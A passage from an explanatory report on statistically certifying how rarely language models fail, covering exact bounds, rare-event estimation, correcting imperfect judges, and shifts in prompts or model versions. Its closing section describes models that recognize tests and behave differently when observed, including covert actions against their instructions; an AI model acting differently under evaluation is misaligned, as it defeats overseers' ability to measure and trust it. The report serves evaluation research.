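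Three of the ten requests account for the entire 24%. BEAVER found almost no probability of a safe answer to these three with any of the prefixes. The Bernstein margin for 50 prompts is 0.21, which reduces their certified leak rate from about 100% to 79%. The certified minimum for the other seven requests is zero, so the average is 3 · 79% / 10, or 24%. Pooling all 500 prompts with Hoeffding's inequality also gives about 24%. The same three requests had the same certified leak rate without the jailbreaks, so the jailbreaks were not responsible.

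For Qwen3-4B, the BEAVER paper certifies that at least 45% of prompts are risky, and *Lumos* certifies an average leak rate of at least 24%. The difference in definition matters little here, since almost every prompt leaks either nearly always or seldom. Most of the gap comes from the choice of requests. About half of the 300 prompts in the BEAVER paper were risky, compared with three of the ten requests in *Lumos*. Allowing for sampling error lowers both figures by about six points.

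Chaudhary and colleagues also sampled one answer per prompt and got Clopper–Pearson bounds of 94% and 99% on the rate of safe answers. They attribute the contrast to the model's default decoding settings, which make unlikely answers even less likely. That can't fully explain it, because if three of the ten requests almost always lead to a leak, about 30% of sampled answers should contain one, even when decoding favors the most probable answers. The two tests probably differed in some other way, such as which addresses counted as leaks, so the result is not good evidence that sampling misses leaks.

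### Long answers and closed models

BEAVER limits answers to 16 or 32 tokens, which is a serious restriction, since a typical chatbot reply has hundreds. It treats an answer that reaches the limit as complete, so one that would turn toxic at the 40th token counts as a pass.

Raising the limit would leave more probability unresolved. A complete answer of 500 tokens would need an average token probability of 98.6% to have a total probability of 0.001, the tolerance in the code and toxicity tests. Hardly any ordinary prose is that predictable. BEAVER could still prove that a model fails if the failures show up early, but it could rarely prove that long answers are safe.

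Even with 32 tokens, 40–54% of the secure-code prompts stayed open, depending on the model. A lower tolerance helps, but each tenfold reduction took five to seven times as many forward passes. For Qwen3-4B, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of open code prompts from 176 to 99 and increased the forward passes per prompt from about 220 to more than 6,000.

The main results also apply only at temperature 1, with no tokens excluded. Companies often use a lower temperature and exclude unlikely tokens. This limit is the easiest to overcome, because BEAVER can compute bounds directly for those settings. At temperature 0.7, with at most 20 tokens to choose from at each step, only 9 of Qwen3-4B's code prompts remained unresolved, compared with 144 at temperature 1, and the computation required fell by almost three quarters.

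BEAVER's bounds are sound for the token probabilities it receives, but these can vary slightly from run to run, so the bounds are not quite as exact in practice as in theory. When Suresh and colleagues repeated a test with the same settings, 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts changed.

Researchers who favor sampling can reply that BEAVER can't handle most important uses. Outside testers have only black-box access to the leading models, as Chaudhary and colleagues point out in *Lumos*. BEAVER doesn't need the weights, but it needs far more token probabilities than a customer of a closed model can normally see. A company could still run BEAVER on its own models before releasing them, but its greater access wouldn't help with long answers. Sampling works for answers of any length, as long as the judge can read them.

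Exact bounds can also be combined with sampling. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before a short answer. Suresh and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task, then used BEAVER to bound the answer that follows each chain. With one of the two models they tested, 7 of the 10 toxicity prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. So exact bounds on the answer are of limited use unless the tester also samples enough chains.

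## How rare a failure testing can rule out

Exact bounds are practical only for short answers, so a company whose model writes long answers has to sample them, even if the failures it worries about are very rare. Critics of certificates accept the arithmetic of sampling but say the resulting bounds are far too loose for the failures that matter most. Several research groups now offer much lower estimates of the failure rate, but without a guarantee.

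### Counting failure-free tests

An assistant with a failure rate of p passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out that rate with one-sided 95% confidence, the hospital needs a clean record long enough that

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the hospital needs about 3/p tests. If it wants to allow for a failure or two, it needs more:

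| Failure rate to rule out | Tests with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

As with looser limits, many good models will not pass. To have a 95% chance of passing the failure-free test, a model must have a true failure rate about 58 times lower than the limit.

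A computer can easily generate three million answers, but a pharmacist who spent one minute checking each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

Even with these bounds, a popular model could fail many times because it receives so many queries. A certified failure rate of 1% still allows 10,000 failures in a million queries. A rate of one in a million allows 1,000 failures in a billion queries, and people query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). To be 95% confident that a model will fail less than once, on average, in its next N queries, a company must first test it on about 3N queries without a failure.

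### The limit in safety-critical software

Engineers ran into this problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is over a million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

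Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the software run for t hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. An assistant that has answered 3,000 questions correctly therefore has about a 50% chance of answering the next 3,000 correctly.

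Fixing the failures that testing finds improves reliability less and less, because testing finds the frequent faults first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault. This is a serious problem for language models because retraining may change any answer, so passes from before the repair are weak evidence about the new version.

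Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect: a company can run thousands of copies at once, far faster than patients ask questions. Butler and Finelli found that their million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day in use but can process ten a second in testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that once testing is cheap, the claim is limited instead by doubts about the accuracy of the judge, which they call the test oracle. If a judge wrongly rejects one good answer in 10,000, three million tests will produce about 300 false alarms. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, that others had attributed to them. How rare a failure testing can rule out depends on the system and the budget.

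### Adding what the tester already knows

A hospital usually has some idea of a model's failure rate before testing it. For example, it may know how the developer's earlier models performed. A Bayesian prior can include this knowledge, but it must assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and those probabilities are difficult to justify.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only one or two statements about the failure rate. The method then finds the prior that, among those consistent with these statements, gives the lowest confidence after the tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calls this the "worst case" prior.

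Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Before testing, it is 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.01%, and it is unwilling to say anything more. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.01% and the other 10% just above 0.1%, where a clean record does least to separate them. After n tests without a failure, the hospital's confidence is

0.9 · 0.9999^n / (0.9 · 0.9999^n + 0.1 · 0.999^n).

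This reaches 95% after 830 tests, compared with 2,995 for the ordinary bound. It needs fewer tests only because the hospital starts with a strong opinion. If the hospital were initially only 50% sure that the rate is at most 0.01%, it would need 3,270 tests.

So the hospital has to justify the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a developer by its record. If all n earlier attempts succeeded and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight earlier models, all with failure rates of at most 0.01%, would therefore justify 90%. Hardly any developer could show this for eight models, and the new model would have to resemble them.

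A single failure also weakens the claim far more than it would in an ordinary test. The hospital's statement is consistent with a prior that puts the whole 90% on a failure rate of exactly zero. One failure rules out that rate, and under the worst prior all the remaining probability is then on rates above 0.1%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes cases like this, in which no amount of failure-free testing can restore the claim. The hospital could avoid this problem by ruling out rates below, say, one in 100,000 beforehand, which is reasonable for a language model. It would then need about 5,400 tests with one failure among them, compared with 4,742 under the ordinary method.

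### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Other methods get more information from each prompt. A prompt that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts is more worrying than one that does so once in a billion, but both will usually pass an ordinary test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure q(x), the probability of a harmful answer, for each sampled prompt. They use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of prompts.

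The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the score −ln(−ln q) of the most dangerous prompts rises linearly with ln n, where n is the number of prompts in which one would expect to find one that bad. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a q of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a q of one in 10,000. Then −ln q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in n, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a q of 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 a q of 1.7%.

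Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be for four Claude models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

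Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted any answer that contained a revealing keyword. The forecasts were more accurate in this test, with an average error of 0.17 powers of ten.

The method assumes that the worst prompts in the large set are more extreme versions of the worst in the small one. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model fail every time. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including the phrase, while 90,000 prompts from users have an 83% chance. If the sample doesn't include it, the ten highest values, and therefore the forecast, are the same as if the phrase didn't exist. Jones and colleagues also assume that the tested prompts come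 from the same distribution as those in use, and they leave uncertainty estimates for their forecasts to later work.

### Making failures common, then reweighting

Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution D′ in which failures are more common than in the distribution of interest, D. To correct for the difference, it counts each failing prompt x as D(x)/D′(x) failures instead of one.

For example, suppose the assistant fails only on one type of question, which makes up one in a million questions under D. The tester chooses a D′ in which that type makes up one in ten. The assistant will fail on about 100 of 1,000 questions drawn from D′, and each failure counts as 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001 failures. The estimate is 100 · 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million, and it takes a thousand questions instead of the millions needed when sampling from D.

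The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many runs, but a single run can be far off. Suppose there are two types of failing question, each with a probability of one in two million, and the tester knows about only one. D′ raises the probability of the first type to one in ten and leaves the second as rare as before. In 1,999 of every 2,000 runs, the second type never comes up, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining run, it comes up once, counts as a full failure, and makes the estimate about a thousand times too high. A tester who does one run will therefore almost certainly get an estimate that is too low, and the results will look stable.

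Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried importance sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of random tokens from eight distributions, such as fragments of Python code. They counted a "failure" whenever the model ranked a particular target token first as its next output, and they chose targets for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They established the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method to run the model only 65,536 times. Their importance samplers looked for inputs that favor the target by using the model's gradients, which indicate how changing an input token would affect the output.

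### Modeling the activations

Wu and Hilton also tested a method that doesn't need to find a failing input. It records the model's internal activations just before the output for a random sample of inputs, and splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every first part with every second part. This turns n real activations into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 could yield 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of artificial activations that would produce the target token.

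The method works if the two parts are independent, but parts that are merely uncorrelated can still take extreme values together. Suppose a failure needs both parts to be extreme, and each is extreme once in 10,000 inputs. The method then estimates a failure rate of one in 100 million, but the true rate is one in 10,000 if the extremes always coincide.

Butler and Finelli warned about the same assumption in aircraft software. Engineers hoped to get high reliability by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if two fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure, and the failures will seem independent. When researchers tested 27 versions of one program on a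 million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions failed independently.

Importance sampling was more accurate than the activation method in Wu and Hilton's tests, and both did better than ordinary sampling. However, before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true failure rates, which a tester wouldn't know in practice.

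Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no failing input and so gave an estimate of zero. The activation method usually overestimated, most of all for the rarest outputs. The paper added a third method, which divides the path to a failure into easier steps. Each step keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token and makes altered copies of them, which then face a stricter threshold in the next step. If one in ten activations passes at each of six steps, the estimate is one in a million.

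The new method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Some of its estimates were far too low, because it draws the altered activations from a fitted distribution that can miss the real extremes. It scored better or about equal when overestimates and underestimates counted the same. The older activation method scored better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as a hospital would presumably want. All these results concern single tokens from very small models, a much simpler case than harmful advice in a page of text.

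### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to answers instead of prompts, using full-length answers from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They first show why this is needed by testing Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most predictable answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74% when they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each.

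Angell and colleagues steer the model to give harmful answers more often by adding a direction to its activations that makes it refuse less. They sample answers from the steered model and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but the original model may almost never give those answers, in which case their weights are tiny. They therefore mix the two models or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

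The method produced estimates that matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

Formally, it requires the steered model to be able to produce every answer the original can, which mixing the two models guarantees. In practice, the steered model must also produce each important kind of harmful answer reasonably often. If steering makes the model comply cheerfully, but the original's rare failures begin with a warning and then give the instructions anyway, the estimate will usually be too low, as with the second type of question above.

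The comparison can't detect this for very rare failures, because Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary attempts. They report that Phi-4 has a five-in-a-trillion probability of answering one request harmfully, but 10,000 harmless answers would only show that the probability is below about three in 10,000. A tiny probability for one wording is also weak evidence about other wordings. When another model rephrased the same request in 25 ways, the estimate for the worst version was 0.15%, which is 300 million times higher than for the original.

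They also used these estimates to forecast the worst prompt in a new set, with good results. But they split the 7,725 rephrased requests at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both sets. This makes the forecast a better test of the method on new wordings than on new kinds of request.

### Guided sequential sampling

Another approach steers the sampling while the answers are being written. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a guide to predict how likely an unfinished answer is to end in the behavior of interest. The program writes many answers in parallel. Every so often it copies those with high predictions and drops others, and it weights the answers to correct for this selection. For example, if five of 100 unfinished answers have started to comply, they might become 60 copies,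 each with a correspondingly smaller weight.

The guide takes the place of the steered model, and its mistakes have a similar effect. If it wrongly rates a certain opening as harmless, the program will tend to drop answers that start that way before they turn harmful. The estimate remains unbiased but will usually be too low.

Zhao and colleagues give a lower and an upper bound on the logarithm of the probability, which can be used to check the result. These bounds hold on average over runs. The upper bound also needs an exact sample of the behavior, meaning a failing answer drawn with the model's own probabilities. If a failure occurs once in a million answers, ordinary sampling takes about a million attempts to find one, which is the work the method was supposed to avoid.

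In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also work with complete answers, moving from one to another in a random walk that favors the rare behavior. Their experiments measure the readability of children's stories written by a small model, so the method is still untested on harmful answers.

### A guarantee in one direction

Importance sampling and guided sequential sampling can guarantee a lower bound on the failure rate, so Nazeri and colleagues are only half right to object that these methods give estimates without guarantees. Both methods give unbiased estimates that are never negative. Such an estimate can be 20 or more times the true rate at most 5% of the time, since otherwise its average would be too high. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower bound, however bad the steering or the guide. For example, an estimate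 of one in 10,000 gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at least one in 200,000.

There is no such rule for the upper bound, because an estimate of zero may only mean that the method missed the prompts that cause failures. A low estimate therefore can't justify releasing a model in the way that a high one can justify holding it back. Jones and colleagues' forecasts and the activation methods don't provide even the lower bound, because they are biased.

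### Checking a small estimate

A certificate that a model fails at most 0.1% of the time is compatible with an estimate that its true failure rate is one in ten million. Whether a company should rely on the estimate depends on how often the estimation method has been badly wrong before.

The company could measure how often the method misses with the same arithmetic it uses for the model. It would draw specifications at random from those it cares about, record the method's estimate for each, and find the true rate by ordinary sampling. An estimate below a tenth of the true rate would count as a miss. If the company found no misses in 59 specifications, it could be 95% confident that the method misses at most 5% of the time. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues were off by more than a factor of ten, in either direction, 28% of the time, so they might well fail this test.

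At failure rates around one in 10,000, the check would take about 100,000 answers per specification, or six million in total. At one in ten million, it would take six billion. So in practice, a company would have to check the method on failures far more common than those it wants to rule out. Butler and Finelli object to this step because a method that is accurate for moderate failure rates may not be accurate for tiny ones. The objection is sound, but the company could at least test whether the errors grow as failures become rarer. Parulekar and Liu found that they do for the older activation method.

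The company could find out faster whether the failure rate is 0.1% or one in ten million by releasing the model to a limited group and judging three million of its answers. It should see about 3,000 failures at the first rate and probably none at the second. A hospital could accept this approach for mistakes that a pharmacist will catch before they reach a patient, but not for a failure that must not happen even once, because the evidence would come only after the failure had happened.

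## Whether a certified rate holds in use

A limited release tests a model on the questions patients actually ask. A certificate computed before release relies on its prompt distribution resembling those questions. Both kinds of evidence also depend on a judge that labels the answers correctly.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Let p be the model's true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and c the share of good answers that it passes. The judge can flag an answer in two ways. It catches a real failure with probability p · s, and it wrongly rejects a good answer with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). The flagged rate is therefore

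q = p · s + (1 − p)(1 − c).

An ordinary certificate bounds q, the rate at which the judge flags answers, not p, the model's true failure rate. If the judge passes a correct answer with probability c = 0.9, it will flag about 10% of a flawless model's answers. More samples narrow the interval around q but don't correct the judge's errors. After 10,000 answers from this model, the 95% interval would run from about 9.4% to 10.6%, although the true failure rate is zero.

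Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that catches 70% of failures and passes 90% of good answers. If a model's true failure rate is p, this judge reports a rate of q = 0.1 + 0.6p on average. The two kinds of mistake cancel when p is 25%. The judge overstates failure rates below that and understates those above it, so a true difference of 10 points between two models shrinks to 6. In simulated tests with 1,000 answers, the uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true failure rate, except at a few values of that rate.

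Judges often err on the lenient side. For the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. But a good model gives so few wrong answers that most of the answers a judge flags can still be false alarms. If a model fails 1% of the time, the judge in the example above flags 10.6% of its answers, and only about one in 15 of those is a real failure.

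### The judge that agreed with people 76% of the time

Chaudhary and colleagues found that the gender judge in the bias certificates agreed with the majority vote of human annotators on 76% of 490 answer pairs. The sample had 70 pairs from each of seven models, and three people annotated each pair.

This agreement figure alone is not enough to correct a certificate, because a tester needs to know s and c separately. A judge with s = c = 0.76 would agree with people 76% of the time and would flag 24% of the pairs from an unbiased model. A judge that never flagged anything would reach the same agreement if 24% of the pairs were biased.

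An appendix to the paper gives the figures needed to estimate s and c. The judge flagged 50% of the pairs that annotators called biased, and annotators agreed with 93% of its flags. Combined with the 76%, these figures imply that annotators found bias in about 45% of the pairs, and that s is 0.5 and c about 0.97. With the jailbreak mixture, GPT-4's average bounds on the rate of biased gender pairs were 4% and 20%. Solving the formula for p gives corrected bounds of about 2% and 36%, which don't account for uncertainty in s and c.

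Because the judge detects few of the biased responses, Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the models are more biased than the certificates indicate. This is right unless the true rate of bias is below about 6%, in which case the judge's false alarms outnumber the biased responses it misses and the certificate overstates the bias.

The correction also assumes that s and c are the same for every model, which can't be true here. The judge flagged roughly 68% of Mistral's pairs with the jailbreak mixture. If it caught only half of all biased pairs, it could flag at most 50%, so it must have caught at least two thirds of Mistral's biased pairs. With c at 0.97, an unbiased model would get no flags in 50 pairs only 22% of the time. Llama-2 7B got none in nearly every gender certificate with the noisy jailbreak, so the judge must have made fewer false alarms on its answers. A proper correction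 would need human labels for each model and kind of prefix.

More observations narrow the interval around q, as with the flawless model, but they don't correct the judge's inaccuracies, although Chaudhary and colleagues also suggest that certification often smooths these out by combining many observations.

The human labels may also be wrong. Chaudhary and colleagues looked at examples that the judge flagged as biased but the annotators passed, and considered them biased.

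### Correcting the rate with human labels

If a tester knows s and c, the formula can be inverted:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The tester estimates s and c from a small sample of human-labeled answers.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the same sample without estimating s or c. It measures how far the judge's flagged rate is from the human failure rate on the labeled answers and subtracts the difference from the flagged rate on the large set. A tuned version, PPI++, computes

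(human failure rate) + λ · (flagged rate on the large set − flagged rate on the labeled set),

and chooses λ to make the variance as small as possible. A poor judge gets a small λ, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels.

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 of the hospital assistant's answers, and a pharmacist labels another 500, chosen at random. The true failure rate is 5%, s is 0.8 and c is 0.95. The judge will flag about 8.75% of the answers. With typical samples, the approximate 95% intervals are:

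| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 8.2–9.3% |
| Pharmacist's 500 labels alone | 3.1–6.9% |
| Inverted formula | 2.2–7.8% |
| PPI | 2.9–7.1% |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.42) | 3.4–6.6% |

Only the narrowest interval misses the true failure rate. The inverted formula and plain PPI both give wider intervals than the human labels alone, because 500 labels leave too much uncertainty about the judge's errors. PPI++ gives a somewhat narrower interval than the human labels alone, equivalent to adding about 230 labels. If the judge caught 95% of failures and passed 99% of good answers, plain PPI would give an interval of 3.9–6.1%.

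Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance than the inverted formula in large samples. They also show that for pass-or-fail labels, no method that makes equally weak assumptions can improve on PPI++ with the best λ.

The advantage of the inverted formula, which Lee and colleagues emphasize, is that it still works if the human-labeled answers contain a different share of failures than the answers under test, as long as s and c stay the same. Suppose the pharmacist's labels came from an older assistant that failed 25% of the time. On those answers, the judge flags 23.75%, 1.25 points too few. PPI would add 1.25 points to the new assistant's 8.75% and estimate a failure rate of 10%, twice the true rate. The inverted formula would still give 5%. So a tester should use PPI++ when the labeled answers are a random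 sample of those under test, and the inverted formula when they come from somewhere else.

When failures are rare, the inverted formula is useful only with an extremely accurate judge. If s equals c and judge labels are unlimited, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that the correction beats using the same number of human labels alone only when the judge is right at least 85% of the time for a failure rate of 50%, 96% for a rate of 5% and 99% for a rate of 1%. None of seven judges was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues' corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate 95–99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

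*Noisy but Valid* uses the correction to test whether the failure rate is below a limit. If the hospital tolerates a 10% failure rate, the judge in the table would flag 0.05 + 0.75 · 0.10 = 12.5% of answers from an assistant exactly at that limit. The assistant passes if its flagged rate is below 12.5% by a margin that allows for sampling error in q, s and c. Most of that margin comes from not knowing s and c exactly, a penalty the paper calls the oracle gap.

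The guarantee is weaker than Clopper–Pearson's because it relies on normal approximations. The risk of passing a bad model is the stated 5% plus an error that shrinks as the samples grow. The paper warns that the approximations can break down when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the pharmacist's 500 labels would most likely include no failures, and so give no information about s. The hospital can still get an exact guarantee by applying Clopper–Pearson to the human labels alone. With 25 failures among the 500 labels, the interval is 3.3–7.3%.

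When labels are scarce, a tester can also accept a little bias to reduce variance. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, do this by estimating p, s and c together while restricting s and c to plausible ranges. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they estimated the judge's errors separately for answers it judged with high and low confidence. The method works well for a single best estimate, but a certificate needs bounds that remain valid even if the plausible ranges are wrong.

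Comparisons between models need human labels too, because a judge may be biased toward one of the models. In an example Arawjo constructed, a judge that favors long answers shows no difference in its scores between an ordinary assistant and one told to write plainly, which makes its answers shorter. When the scores are corrected using 15 human labels for each version, the plain version scores higher.

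### The reply that benchmarks use the same judges

Suresh and colleagues defend BEAVER, their method for exact bounds, against this objection. They write that benchmarks and attack tests rely on the same judges, or oracles, so "if the oracles are unreliable, all benchmarking is unreliable."

This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers benchmarks, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs to know the true failure rate. A judge's mistakes also matter more as the bounds get tighter. On the privacy task, BEAVER's average bounds were at most 4.3 points apart, and a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of good answers would distort the result by more than that. The hospital's best protection is to test with questions that have definite answers, such as the multiple-choice medical questions. Where it needs free-form answers, it should budget for human labels.

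### When people send different prompts

Even with a perfect judge, a certificate covers only its own prompt distribution D. Let D′ be the distribution in use, and let q(x) again be the failure probability on a single prompt x. The failure rate changes by

p′ − p = Σ [D′(x) − D(x)] · q(x).

Since q(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the model always fails on the prompts that have become more likely and never fails on the rest. It then equals the *total variation distance* between D and D′, which is half the sum of |D′(x) − D(x)| over all prompts. The failure rate can therefore rise or fall by at most this distance.

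When the probabilities of the medicines assistant's three questions change from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the distance between the two distributions is 0.30. The failure rate falls by 9.9 points, which is within the limit of 30 points.

The distance is hard to find. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) proves the same bound for the false-alarm rate of a detector of AI-written text, and notes that a numerical guarantee requires a justified upper limit on the distance, which a small sample from real use can't provide without further assumptions. For certificates built from templates, the distance is probably so close to 1 that the bound allows any failure rate, since patients hardly ever type exactly what the program generates.

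A tester can get a useful bound by assuming that wording doesn't affect the failure rate within a type of question, so that the assistant fails on questions about drug combinations, for example, equally often in the test and in use. Then only the mix of types matters, and the hospital can measure that from its records. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, warn that such corrections handle only the observed differences between the test and use. Patients' prompts may also differ from the test prompts in ways that nobody recorded, such as how many symptoms the patients leave out. Lin and colleagues derive worst-case bounds that depend on the strength of these unobserved differences, which the tester still has to judge.

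For small failure rates, a limit on how much likelier any prompt becomes is more useful than the total variation distance. If D′(x) ≤ k · D(x) for every prompt, then

p′ = Σ D′(x) · q(x) ≤ k · Σ D(x) · q(x) = k · p.

If no prompt is more than 10 times as likely in use as in the test, a certified bound of 1% on the failure rate becomes a bound of 10% in use. To guarantee at most 1% in use, the hospital would have to certify 0.1%, which takes 2,995 tests without a failure instead of 299. If instead the two distributions differ by a total variation distance of 0.30, the 1% bound becomes 31%.

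The bound k · p holds only if the test could have produced every prompt people send. If a share ε of real prompts falls outside the limit, the bound becomes k · p + ε, because the model might fail on all of those prompts. For example, if k · p is 10% and ε is 5%, the bound becomes 15%.

Drawing the test prompts at random from real questions would be better. The certificate would then cover the period they came from, and the remaining risk would be that use changes later. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies this risk for systems that answer only when they are confident enough, and states that all its formal guarantees apply to the distribution used for certification. When the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% in one test, precision under the old settings fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data to match the new mix restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered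 only 45.5% of requests.

Reweighting does not help if people send the same requests but the right answers change, for example because new guidelines alter the recommended dose of a drug. The hospital would then need fresh labels. It might not notice the change for some time, since monitoring with 2,000 probes detected a 2.5% change of this kind only 11.3% of the time.

### Updates to the model

A certificate also stops applying when a company changes the weights, the system prompt or the sampling settings. The bounds for a change in prompts also work for a change in answers. If an update moves at most 2% of the probability from some answers to others, averaged over prompts, the failure rate rises by at most 2 percentage points.

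A tester with access to token probabilities can calculate how much more likely each answer has become. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) does this by summing the differences in the tokens' log probabilities. In principle, the tester could use these ratios to reweight old labeled answers instead of collecting new ones. But small differences accumulate over a long answer. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 145 times as likely, and a few such answers could dominate the estimate.

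Running the certificate again is usually simpler, since the automated part may take only minutes. The human labels cost more and may also need replacing. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) shows that a correction can fail even when the prompts are identical, because a new model may write in a style that raises or lowers the judge's scores. It recommends checking the correction on human-labeled answers from each new model and, if the check fails, either redoing the correction or making no claim about the model's absolute score.

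A customer has to know when the model has changed. A hospital that uses a model through an API should therefore certify a fixed version and keep using that version until it has tested the next one.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that can detect testing may behave differently in use. Suppose a medical assistant classifies 80% of test prompts as tests. It fails on 1% of the prompts it classifies as tests and on 5% of those it classifies as real patients' questions. Its measured failure rate is 0.8 · 1% + 0.2 · 5% = 1.8%. If it classifies 10% of real questions as tests, its failure rate in use is 4.6%, and running more test prompts would not reveal the difference.

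Models can often recognize tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which the best of nine leading models scored 0.83, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of six open models, scoring above 0.7 for each.

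Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) makes this distinction and cites a 2025 study in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, meaning a difference in how often a model goes along with requests depending on whether it believes it is being observed. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments showing that when models reason about being in a test, this can reduce covert actions against their instructions, and that removing the reasoning can increase them. The effect probably depends on the model and the behavior, so a tester should measure it for the model in question.

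Developers have started to check whether models recognize when they are being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam language model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in real traffic. The rates were similar except on the jailbreak evaluation. That exception matters because many certificates use jailbreaks. According to the report, a model may also recognize a test without mentioning it.

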